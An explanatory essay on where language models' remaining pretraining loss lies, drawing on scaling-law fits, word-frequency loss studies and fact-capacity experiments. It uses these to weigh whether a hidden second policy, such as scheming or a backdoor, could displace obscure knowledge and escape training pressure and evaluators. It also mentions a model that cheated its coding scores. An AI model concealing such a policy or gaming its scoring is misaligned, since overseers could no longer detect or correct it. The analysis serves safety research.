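# Where a language model's remaining loss lies, and what a hidden second policy would cost

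## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. It has numerical weights, also called parameters, often many billions of them. The first stage of training, called pretraining, adjusts these weights so that the model's predictions fit a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge of language and the world, and later stages teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. No model predicts text perfectly, and a common view is that the errors remaining after pretraining are mostly in rare words and rare facts, such as the birthplace of a minor novelist.

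That view bears on the AI safety question of whether a model could contain a hidden disposition to depart from its trained behavior when an opportunity comes. Storing the disposition would take up room in the weights. If it displaced only obscure knowledge that hardly affects the training score and that testers rarely check, the disposition would barely worsen the score and would be hard to detect. Whether this is so depends on where the model's remaining error lies and on what a network loses when room runs short.

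### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The penalty, called surprise, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token, so the penalty is zero when p is 1.

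Suppose a text begins "The novelist was born in" and goes on "the town of Szentes". A model might do as follows (treating the town's name as a single token, though in practice it would probably be several):

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Surprise in nats |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| town | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| of | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Szentes | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The average over the four tokens, 1.75 nats, is the cross-entropy loss on this text. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.) The same average over all pretraining text is the pretraining loss. In this example, the town's name accounts for two thirds of the total. If the model had stored the novelist's birthplace and given "Szentes" a probability of 0.5, the average would have dropped to 0.78.

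### What a better model could still remove

Knowing the birthplace would not have helped much in predicting "town", because the writer could have written "the city of" or gone straight to the name, and nothing earlier in the text settles which. Some surprise of this kind would remain for any predictor, however large, and it makes up the irreducible loss. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, identifies this loss with the conditional entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty about what comes next that remains because the model's input lacks the relevant information. The rest is reducible loss, which a larger or better trained model could remove.

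The standard way of separating the two comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with a formula of this form:

L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L0 is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. The term B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b from the runs. The exponents a and b set how fast the two terms shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann's team obtained L0 = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

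Those values need a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the runs from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting procedure, it turned out, had stopped too early. The new values are L0 = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann's team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

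1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974 nats.

So the reducible part comes to about 0.157 nats, or 8% of the loss. With the original constants it would be nearer 12%.

L0 is an extrapolation to infinite model size and infinite data, so its value depends on the formula used. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits a rival formula, Farseer, to models of program code and gets an irreducible loss close to zero. Its theoretical argument is that a finite body of text contains long, nearly deterministic patterns, which a model with enough context could use to predict the text almost perfectly. This supports a low floor more strongly for a fixed collection of text than for text not yet written. Still, the 8% figure depends on the choice of formula as well as on the data.

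Adding the two shortfalls together is also a simplification. *Skaling* (2026) links the effects of model size and data instead of treating them as independent, and predicts losses more accurately in most of its tests. Majumdar derives a formula in which only the larger shortfall counts, and the additive version is the special case where size and data are in balance.

### Capacity

Capacity is the amount of information a network can store in its weights, which researchers have measured in bits per parameter. A model is capacity-bound if it would predict better with more capacity and the same training data. Under the additive formula, every finite model is capacity-bound to some degree because A/N^a never reaches zero, but the degree varies a great deal. Doubling Chinchilla's parameters while keeping its data the same would lower the loss by about 0.018 nats, less than 1%.

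Small models trained for a very long time are a different case. Hoffmann's results led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often go far past that ratio because small models are cheap to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the corrected formula, extrapolated well beyond the runs used to fit it, puts the shortfall from size at 0.173 nats and the shortfall from data at 0.032. Most of the improvement still available to this model would therefore come from making it larger.

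On Majumdar's version a model can also have capacity to spare. If data is the scarcer resource, extra parameters bring almost no improvement.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test for the benefit of size alone. It counts only the loss that a larger model removes on a finite budget and that a smaller one would never remove, even with unlimited data. The paper also shows why capacity differs from the ability to represent a solution. In its simulations, the small networks could represent any one of the tasks, but the tasks competed for the same neurons, and the rare and complicated ones lost out.

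### Zipf's law and the long tail

The things that compete for capacity differ enormously in how often they appear. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often. If the law held exactly for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the top word would make up about 9% of all text, and the word at rank 10,000 would appear once in about 114,000 words. The 40,000 words below that rank would each be even rarer, but together they would make up 14% of the text.

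Facts and skills also have a long tail, and Huang and colleagues assume a similar power law for the tasks in their simulations. But a fact can be rare even when the words that state it are common. The word "Paris" is common, but the training text may state only twice that a particular forgotten chemist was born there. A model that lacks this fact will have high loss on a common token, so a list of high-loss tokens is not enough to identify which knowledge is missing.

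### Scheming and second policies

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines scheming as performing well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer understands that it is in training and behaves well to serve goals beyond training. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for any covert pursuit of goals that differ from the intentions or interests of a system's developers or deployers.

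A policy is a way of choosing behavior across situations. A second policy is another one in the same network, alongside the policy that training rewards. Examples would include a disposition to scheme and a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. One network can hold quite different dispositions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, cites a model built by Anthropic researchers that tried to cheat its scoring in coding tasks but behaved as intended in ordinary chat.

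It is less clear how separate the second policy would be from the rest of the model, and the extra storage it would need depends on this. *Training Trace Priors*, a set of working notes on how to discourage deceptive models, describes distinct machinery that determines when and how to defect and that never becomes active during training. Such machinery would need its own weights. A commenter on the notes objects that deception might not need separate parts. A network that has learned addition only from single digits may correctly answer 10 + 2 with the same algorithm, and harmful behavior might likewise come from ordinary learned abilities when the model receives unusual inputs. In that case, the second policy would need hardly any storage beyond what the first already uses.

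### The argument in four premises

The argument about the cost of a second policy runs as follows:

1. A second policy occupies capacity that the network could have used for prediction.
2. When capacity is short, training gives up the least valuable content first.
3. The least valuable content is obscure knowledge.
4. Losing obscure knowledge adds little to the loss and is hard to notice.

Premise 1 is assumed throughout. It holds if the model is capacity-bound and the second policy needs its own parameters, which Carlsmith suggests the extra reasoning involved in scheming might require. If the model had spare capacity, or the second policy reused existing machinery, the policy would displace little or nothing and reduce predictive accuracy even less. Assuming the premise therefore gives the largest reduction in accuracy that the second policy is likely to cause. "Displacement" here means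 the model's loss of content to the second policy.

In premise 2, a piece of content is "valuable" to the extent that it lowers the average loss for the capacity it takes up, regardless of its importance to people. Storing the novelist's birthplace, in the example above, saves 3.9 nats each time a text mentions it. If that happens once in a billion tokens, the average loss falls by about four billionths of a nat. A regularity of punctuation that saves only a hundredth of a nat, but on every tenth token, lowers the average loss by a thousandth of a nat, as much as roughly 250,000 such birthplaces. A network short of capacity does better to keep the punctuation regularity unless storing it takes more capacity than all those birthplaces together. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this ordering for a simplified network in which every feature takes up the same capacity. The best such network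 keeps the features with the highest product of frequency and size.

Marginal content is the content at the edge of this ranking, which a model would lose first with slightly less capacity and gain first with slightly more. Premise 3 equates it with obscure knowledge, but that does not follow from the arithmetic and would have to be established by measurement. A rarely used method of reasoning can rank as low as a rarely mentioned town, and so can a faint regularity in very common words if it reduces the loss very little each time.

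Premise 4 has two halves, and each supports its own conclusion. If the added loss is small, then training exerts only weak selection pressure against a second policy. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, favors a network without the policy only to the extent that its loss is lower, and Carlsmith thinks other influences on training could easily outweigh differences of this size. This reasoning covers only the pressure from worse prediction. Weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks weights during training, separately works against machinery that never helps lower the loss. Participants in the discussion under *Training Trace Priors* disagree about whether a hidden policy could escape it. Later training, which rewards success at tasks, could add pressures in either direction.

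The other conclusion is that if the missing content is scattered and obscure, a model with a second policy should score about as well on ordinary tests as one without it, so evaluators could not tell from its scores what it had lost. This conclusion and the one about weak training pressure could each hold without the other. Pretraining accumulates its signal over trillions of tokens, so it can act on a difference in loss too small for a test of a few thousand questions to detect. Conversely, missing content that barely changes the average loss could still be obvious to anyone who asked about the right subject.

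## Common words, rare words and the share of loss each carries

A rare word is usually hard to predict, but it appears so seldom that it adds little to the average loss over all text. Rare words can therefore have a high loss per appearance but only a small share of the total loss, so whether a model's errors are "mostly in rare words" depends on the measure. Their share of the improvement when a model grows can differ from both. That share is the most relevant to marginal content because it shows where extra capacity goes.

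Suppose, with invented numbers, that three groups of words have these losses in a small model and a large one:

| Words | Share of text | Loss per appearance, small model | Loss per appearance, large model | Share of small model's total loss | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 75% | 2.4 nats | 2.2 nats | 58% | 48% |
| Less common | 24% | 5.0 nats | 4.4 nats | 39% | 46% |
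| Rarest | 1% | 10.0 nats | 8.0 nats | 3% | 6% |

The small model's total loss is 0.75 × 2.4 + 0.24 × 5.0 + 0.01 × 10.0 = 3.10 nats, and the large model's is 2.79. Each appearance of one of the rarest words adds about four times as much loss as an appearance of a common word, and that loss falls ten times as much between the small model and the large one. But the rarest words account for only 3% of the total loss and 6% of the total improvement.

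Some studies also report an average loss that counts each distinct word once, however often it appears. This average gives "the" the same weight as "telescope", so multiplying it by the words' share of the text does not give their share of the loss.

### What the 2,500 commonest words carry

Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, measured loss word by word to find out why language models improve with a larger vocabulary of tokens. Kim trained models with 85 million parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, on about 40 billion characters of educational web pages, and tested them on another 5 billion characters from the same collection. The vocabularies ranged from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, and the rest of the training stayed the same. Because a small vocabulary splits some words into several tokens, Kim added up the losses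 of each word's tokens to compare whole words. Each result is based on five runs with different random seeds.

The 2,500 most common words made up 74.4% of the text and accounted for nearly 75% of the total loss, so their average loss per appearance was about the same as that of other words. Small words such as "the", "but" and "with" can be hard to predict because they often come at points where the writer could have continued in many ways. The group also extends well beyond small words. If Zipf's law held exactly for 50,000 words, the word at rank 2,500 would appear only about once in 28,000 words, so the group could include many ordinary nouns and well-known names.

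Enlarging the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens lowered the average loss, counting each word once, by about 0.1 nats on the 2,500 most common words but raised it from 11.18 to 13.40 nats on the 20,000 rarest. The total loss still fell, from 3.179 to 3.136 nats. In a 450-million-parameter network, the larger vocabulary also raised the loss on the rarest words, by 3 nats, and lowered the total by 0.1 nats.

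A model can therefore get much worse at predicting its rarest words and still score better overall, as premise 4 requires. The cause here was vocabulary size, though, rather than displacement. With a large vocabulary, more rare words become tokens of their own, and the model sees each of those tokens too seldom to predict it well.

Larger vocabularies also added parameters, since every token needs its own entry in the network. When Kim shrank the rest of the network to keep the total near 124 million parameters, increasing the vocabulary from 24,000 to 49,000 tokens raised the loss from 3.179 to 3.563 nats. The improvement from a larger vocabulary therefore depended on leaving the rest of the network at full size.

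### How the gain from a larger model divides

Kim also held the vocabulary fixed and compared models of different sizes, starting with Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. On the 2,500 most common words, the average loss fell from 4.48 nats in the model with 160 million parameters to 3.76 in the one with 1 billion and 3.38 in the one with 6.9 billion.

These averages apparently count each word once. If 3.38 nats were the average over running text, words making up three quarters of that text would contribute about 2.5 nats, which is more than the whole loss of the largest model. To see how much of the gain comes from common words, one has to multiply each model's total loss by the share that Kim reports for them. The table does this for Pythia and for OLMo-2, a more recent open family that Kim tested in an appendix:

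| Model | Total loss | Share from the 2,500 commonest words | Loss from those words | Loss from all other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 4.32 nats | 48% | 2.07 nats | 2.25 nats |
| Pythia 1B | 2.51 nats | about 70% | 1.76 nats | 0.75 nats |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.26 nats | about 70% | 1.58 nats | 0.68 nats |
| OLMo-2 1B | 2.35 nats | 71% | 1.67 nats | 0.68 nats |
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.12 nats | 72.5% | 1.54 nats | 0.58 nats |

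Total loss falls by 2.06 nats from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, and common words account for only 0.49 of that, about a quarter. The 160-million-parameter model looks like an outlier, though, so this split may not show that growth mostly helps the less common words. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared Pythia models that differ only in their random seed, and the publicly released 160M model failed its check for abnormally high loss. On the paper's test text, the normal 160M models had a loss about a third higher than a pair of 6.9B models. In Kim's data, the 160M model's loss is almost double that of the 6.9B model.

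As Pythia grows from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, common words account for about 70% of its gain, but this figure is calculated from two approximate shares. The OLMo-2 shares are more precise and give a figure of about 57%, with the other 43% coming from the remaining quarter or so of the text. Even this split is rough, because an error of one percentage point in either share would move it by nine or ten points.

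Kim concludes that enlarging a model mainly reduces the loss on common words. In the OLMo-2 figures, common words do account for more of the total reduction, but only by a modest margin. Per appearance, the loss fell more on less common words. Assuming the 2,500 most common words make up three quarters of the test text, as they do in Kim's training text, their loss fell by about 0.18 nats per appearance, compared with about 0.39 for all other words.

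Loss on the very rarest words fell much less with model size than loss on the most common ones. For this comparison, Kim took word frequencies from a Google list based on about a trillion words of web text and treated the last 10,000 of its 333,333 entries as rare. Each word again counted once. From 1 billion to about 7 billion parameters, loss on the 2,500 most common words fell by 0.46 nats in Pythia and 0.40 in OLMo-2, while loss on the rare words fell by only 0.06 and 0.08.

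### The rarest fifth of running text

An earlier study seems to contradict that last result. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), studying human reading in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, found that large models outperform small ones most at predicting rare words. People tend to spend longer on words to which a language model assigns low probability, but larger models' probabilities predict reading times less well than those of smaller models.

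To find out why, Oh's team ran 25 models of 70 million to 66 billion parameters on four English texts for which researchers had recorded reading times: a set of stories, newspaper editorials, an Agatha Christie novel and a collection of short passages. The team sorted the words by how often each appears in a large body of text and divided them into five equal groups. The difference in average surprise between small and large models was greatest in the rarest fifth. Large models predicted these words so well that the models' surprise values no longer reflected how long people spent reading them.

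Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue instead that human reading times follow simple statistics of short word sequences, and that the predictions of advanced models move away from those statistics. They do not dispute that stronger models predict rare words better.

Kim and Oh's team define rare words very differently. Oh's rarest group is a fifth of all the words in the text, counting repeats. Under an exact Zipf's law with 50,000 words, that fifth would start at about rank 5,000, and about three fifths of it would be words ranked between 5,000 and 20,000. Readers often skip short, common words, and Oh's team left skipped words out of the eye-tracking data, so their fifth was probably somewhat rarer than this. Kim's rarest words appear about once in 100 million words, nearly a thousand times less often than a word at rank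 10,000 would. Oh's rarest fifth therefore consists mainly of words that appear many times in a model's training data, and it overlaps heavily with the quarter of the text outside Kim's 2,500 most common words.

The two studies agree on that comparison. The OLMo-2 figures show less common words improving about twice as much per appearance as common ones. Oh's team found that, by the end of training, the gap between small and large models was larger for each successive fifth of words, from the most common to the rarest. The same pattern seems to hold within Kim's common words. In OLMo-2, their loss fell by 0.32 nats when each word counted once, but by only about 0.18 when words were weighted by frequency, so the less common members of the group must have improved more than words like "the" and "of".

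The trend does not hold for extremely rare words, where Kim found almost no gain. One possible reason is that even the larger model saw these words too rarely to learn much about when they occur. Another is that many are names or odd strings that can't be predicted from the preceding text. Kim's averages don't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, such words make up so little of the text that they hardly affect the total.

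A model can get better at predicting rare words by using earlier text, not only by storing more facts. A name that appeared on an earlier page is much easier to predict the second time if the model uses that page. Oh and colleagues tested this by cutting off the earlier text. Every Pythia model then predicted rare words less well, and the larger models' predictions worsened more. The larger models still predicted rare words better with only nine tokens of context, so they had also learned stronger links between neighboring words. Some of those links may be facts, such as which surname goes with which first name, and others are ordinary phrases. Larger models may also have memorized parts of the Christie novel, which is freely available online, but the pattern was the same in the other three texts.

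### When a common word completes a rare fact

Sorting losses by word frequency also doesn't show how much of the loss on common words comes from missing knowledge, as with the forgotten chemist born in Paris. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) give another example, "Vänern is the largest lake in", where the next word is almost certainly "Sweden".

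Many obscure facts end in a common word or number. The year a small railway opened also appears in thousands of unrelated sentences, and many minor politicians had a daughter called Anna, which is a common name. Populations and dates are written in digits, which are among the most common symbols. A rare word can also complete a widely stated fact. "Mitochondria" is an uncommon word, but many texts call mitochondria the powerhouse of the cell.

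A word's average loss is almost useless for detecting missing facts. Suppose "Anna" appears a million times in a body of text, and two of those appearances name a particular politician's daughter. A model that does not know her name might have an extra 4 nats of loss on each, but this would raise the average loss on "Anna" by only eight millionths of a nat. Kim's 75% therefore cannot be used to estimate how much of the loss comes from missing facts. The 57% of OLMo-2's gain that falls on common words could include learning many obscure facts or hardly any.

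In Kim's data, the 2,500 most common words make up between 72% and 78% of the text in four standard benchmarks, so a model that predicts those words better also does better on the benchmarks. But this shared vocabulary is limited evidence about which abilities the benchmarks test, because answering a question made up entirely of common words can still require knowing a rare fact.

The word frequencies of a large body of text do contain some information about its subject matter. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models on four collections of web text and tested them on ten benchmarks. A model generally did better on a benchmark when the word frequencies in its training text were closer to those in the benchmark. All four collections contained practically every word in the benchmarks, so they differed in how often those words appeared.

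They then selected training documents to match the word frequencies of seven chosen benchmarks. As the match improved, accuracy on those seven rose, but accuracy on four others showed no such trend. Text whose word frequencies match a benchmark's is presumably more often about the subjects it tests. Word frequency is therefore a fair guide to broad topics, but two collections with the same word frequencies could still describe completely different lakes, railways and politicians.

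### How much of the loss on common words is irreducible

Most of the loss on common words is probably irreducible. The corrected fit to Hoffmann's runs put the reducible part of Chinchilla's loss at about 8%. Suppose common words account for 70% of the loss in such a model, as Kim found in smaller ones. Even if all the reducible loss fell on common words, it would be only 8/70, or 11%, of their loss. It could instead fall entirely on the other words and make up 27% of theirs. Common words can therefore account for most of the total loss but little or none of the reducible part.

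If the remaining improvement is split between common words and other words as it was from one OLMo-2 model to the other, about 6.5% of the loss on common words and 11.5% of the loss on other words would be reducible. This is a rough guess, since later gains may be split differently.

A newer estimate of the floor gives similar results for the best models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted the losses of five model families on recent web text, using the same irreducible loss for all of them. Their best value was 0.317 nats per byte (a token covers between four and five bytes of this text). The best open model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, reached 0.334, so about 5% of its loss would be reducible. Floors between 0.260 and 0.334 also fitted acceptably, so the reducible part could be anywhere from 0 to 22%. The zero comes from a rule that the floor cannot exceed a loss some model has already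 reached. If the reducible part were 22% and all of it fell on common words, it would make up 31% of the loss on those words.

For weaker models this limit is much looser. With the same floor of 0.317, more than a third of the 6.9B Pythia models' loss would be reducible. If the true floor were close to zero, as the rival formula for program code implies, there would be no useful limit.

Some researchers have tried to separate the two kinds of loss for individual tokens. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, gave a model with about a billion parameters further training on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and tracked its loss on about 320,000 test tokens. They fitted a straight line to each token's loss over time and counted any change of more than 0.2 nats as a rise or fall. The rest they divided by whether the final loss was above or below average:

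| Course of the loss | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Stayed low | 51% |
| Fell | 26% |
| Rose | 12% |
| Stayed high | 11% |

Lin's team suggests that loss on the last group stayed high because those tokens are inherently unpredictable. This is only partly convincing, because loss would also stay high on a fact that the 15 billion tokens never stated, even though a model could learn it from other text. Wang (2026) also found, in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, that models learn individual tokens in fairly sudden steps, so a loss that has stayed flat may still drop later. The last group is 11% of the tokens, but it must account for more than 11% of the loss because its loss per token stayed high.

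The tokens with the most erratic losses came mainly from messy text such as gibberish, timetables and bibliographic references, but they also included common conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks. A conjunction can be unpredictable because the writer was free to choose another. A time in a train timetable may be just as hard to predict, although it is a fixed fact that a model could in principle store.

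Lin and colleagues applied the idea by training a second model on carefully chosen mathematical text. For each token, they subtracted the second model's loss from the loss of the model they were training, and they trained only on the 60% of tokens with the largest difference. Average accuracy on nine sets of mathematics questions rose from 21.6% to 38.1%. The difference reflects how much a token resembles the chosen text as well as how much a model could still learn from it. A birthplace that the second model had never seen would have a small difference and be left out of training.

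Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. When a 7-billion-parameter model's prediction of the next token was uncertain and a 30- or 65-billion-parameter model's was nearly certain, they classed the small model's uncertainty as a lack of knowledge. In newly written Wikipedia articles, such tokens tended to be dates, names of people and technical terms, which fits the common view that larger models have learned more facts. Much more often, though, both models' predictions were uncertain at the same tokens.

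They also showed that a simple classifier reading the small model's internal activity could often tell the two cases apart. On Wikipedia text it scored 0.93 or better, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second method, which doesn't need a larger model, puts a possible answer in the prompt and checks whether the model repeats it. This method scored at most about 0.7 on the same family of models and barely beat chance on Pythia.

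These experiments used equal numbers of knowable and unknowable tokens, so they do not show how much of the loss comes from each. The method also misclassifies a fact as unknowable if the larger model has not learned it either, and this mistake is more likely for more obscure facts.

Comparing several models of the same size avoids the need for a larger one. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) estimates both kinds of uncertainty from a group of models and finds that each varies greatly from token to token. Averaging the models' predictions lowers the loss where they disagree, and any loss this removes must have been reducible. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of two separately trained 6.9B Pythia models cut the loss from 0.492 to 0.480 nats per byte.

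They also sorted tokens into six groups by how uncertain another model was about them. As the Pythia models grew, disagreement shrank quickly on the easy tokens and slowly on the hard ones. So at least some of the loss on highly uncertain tokens is reducible. But they estimate that averaging even a large set of 6.9B models would recover only about 15% of the reducible loss. The rest comes from errors the models share, which would include not knowing facts too rare for any of them to have learned.

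## Rare facts and model size

Asking a model questions can show which facts it lacks, which averages over words can't. In a closed-book test, the model has to answer from its weights, without a search engine or supporting text. The year a small railway opened then counts as one obscure fact, even if its digits are common. Larger models answer more such questions correctly, which is the main evidence that extra parameters are used for obscure knowledge.

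### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues compared models' answers with the number of training documents that supported each answer. They counted the documents using entity linking, in which software matches names in a text to database entries. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They processed 2.1 terabytes of text this way, including the English training data of two open model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

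The counts are rough. When the team checked 300 of the matched documents by hand, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained some relevant information. Even so, accuracy followed the counts closely. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

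Counts of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, predicted accuracy less well. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, these counts had no relation to accuracy. So accuracy depended on how often the text stated the fact, and a famous name did not help if the text rarely stated it.

Kandpal's team found that people given the supporting text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Questions about rare facts were therefore not inherently harder. GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern when given the right Wikipedia paragraph, so they could read and use rare facts that they had not stored.

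To test whether the documents caused the correct answers, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. They then grouped questions by number of relevant documents, chose 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the remaining text, about 70% of the original. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, though it also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a little of the drop. The deletion made little difference on the rarest facts, because the first model seldom answered those questions correctly either. The causal evidence is therefore strongest for well-documented facts.

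Models do poorly on rare facts partly because those facts have little effect on the weights during training. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) call this gradient dilution in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. A fact's average effect on the weights is proportional to how often it appears, and updates from more common text can overwrite that effect between appearances.

Larger models did better on both rare and common facts. On trivia questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the one with 560 million parameters. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count. Kandpal and colleagues extended that line and estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy on these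 questions (their introduction gives 10^15). The higher figure comes from extending the line to a model over five million times larger than the largest BLOOM model, trained on the same text, so it is mainly of historical interest.

### How many bits a parameter can store

If larger models know more because they can store more, their capacity should be measurable. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) measured it in *Physics of Language Models* using invented biographies. A program randomly chose each imaginary person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, then wrote these details out in varied sentences. Because the details were random, a model could not work out one from another and had to store each separately.

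Random choice also makes the amount of information exact. Picking one of 200 birth cities takes log2(200) = 7.6 bits, and all of a person's details together take 47.6 bits. The amount that a trained model has stored is then

bits stored per person = 47.6 − remaining loss on that person's details, in bits.

If the remaining loss were 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, the model would have stored 33.2 bits about that person. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the stored bits for everyone, include a smaller amount for the names, and divide by the number of parameters. They leave out the loss on stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", so they don't use the ordinary average loss, which counts such phrases as much as the facts.

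Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100. Every statement of a fact counts as an exposure, whatever its wording, so a single pass through a large collection of text can include thousands of exposures to a well-known fact. At these rates, storing a birth city takes the capacity of about four parameters with 1,000 exposures and about eight with 100. They calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

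The rate may be lower for rare facts because each one needs more parameters, or because 100 exposures are too few for training to make full use of the network. The second explanation must be at least partly right, since the same networks stored twice as much after more training. A model can therefore lack many rare facts and still have unused capacity.

Junk in the training text lowers the figure much further. When the researchers mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the models' capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. With the same junk but 1,000 exposures per fact, capacity was within a factor of 1.3 of what the models had stored from 100 exposures without junk. Putting a special token before all useful text, much as a web address might identify a page as Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. Web text contains a lot of material that is useless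 for learning facts, so 2 bits per parameter is a figure for favorable conditions.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by training models on random text. They drew sequences of 64 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. Because the text has no patterns, a model can reduce the bits needed to encode it only by memorizing it. As the number of sequences grew, the total stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters stored 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

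Several differences between the experiments probably explain the gap between 2 and 3.6. The count for random sequences includes everything the model has to learn. The biography models also had to learn the sentence patterns and connect each detail with a name, so that they could use it to answer a new question. This takes up capacity but isn't included in the count.

The number of times the models saw each item also differs. The random-sequence models trained on about 2 billion sequences, counting repeats, so each sequence in a collection of 36,000 would have appeared more than 50,000 times. In the largest collection, each sequence appeared only about 256 times, and one model stored little more than half its maximum. Both numbers are best read as what particular training procedures achieved, since a model trained with a better procedure might store more.

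Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorize individual passages until they reach capacity, then rely increasingly on patterns that many passages share. They mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, which is too little to keep more than a tiny fraction of the particular details in the text.

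### 1,400 questions in seven tiers

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses the link between facts and capacity to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. The test has 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out from other knowledge. Many ask what year a university, museum or town was founded. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

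Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six reference models of increasing ability. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answered it and the second did not. A model's overall score is its average accuracy across the tiers. Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, or 4.8 points for each doubling. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

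The gain differed greatly from tier to tier:

| Tier | Reference model that answers these questions | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
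| 7 | None of the six | 2.2 |

Even small models answer most of tier 1, and no open model does well on tier 7, so accuracy can't rise much on either. On the tiers between them, accuracy starts low, climbs steeply over some range of model sizes, then levels off. The harder the tier, the larger the size at which this climb occurs. The marginal facts therefore depend on the model's size. A model with 20 billion parameters would mostly gain facts that a much larger one already has, while a model with a trillion would gain facts that very few people would ask about.

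Some of this steady rise with size comes from the method. Li sorted the questions into tiers according to which models could answer them, and discarded about 15% of candidate questions because a weaker reference model had succeeded where a stronger one failed. Li also refitted the line leaving out each model in turn, but that doesn't remove the bias because the questions stay the same.

Other tests show the same trend without this kind of selection. Kandpal's team sorted questions by document counts and found a nearly straight line. On SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions, model size accounted for 90% of the variation in scores among the ten open models with published results. The slope of 15.9 points may be somewhat inflated, but the direction is well supported.

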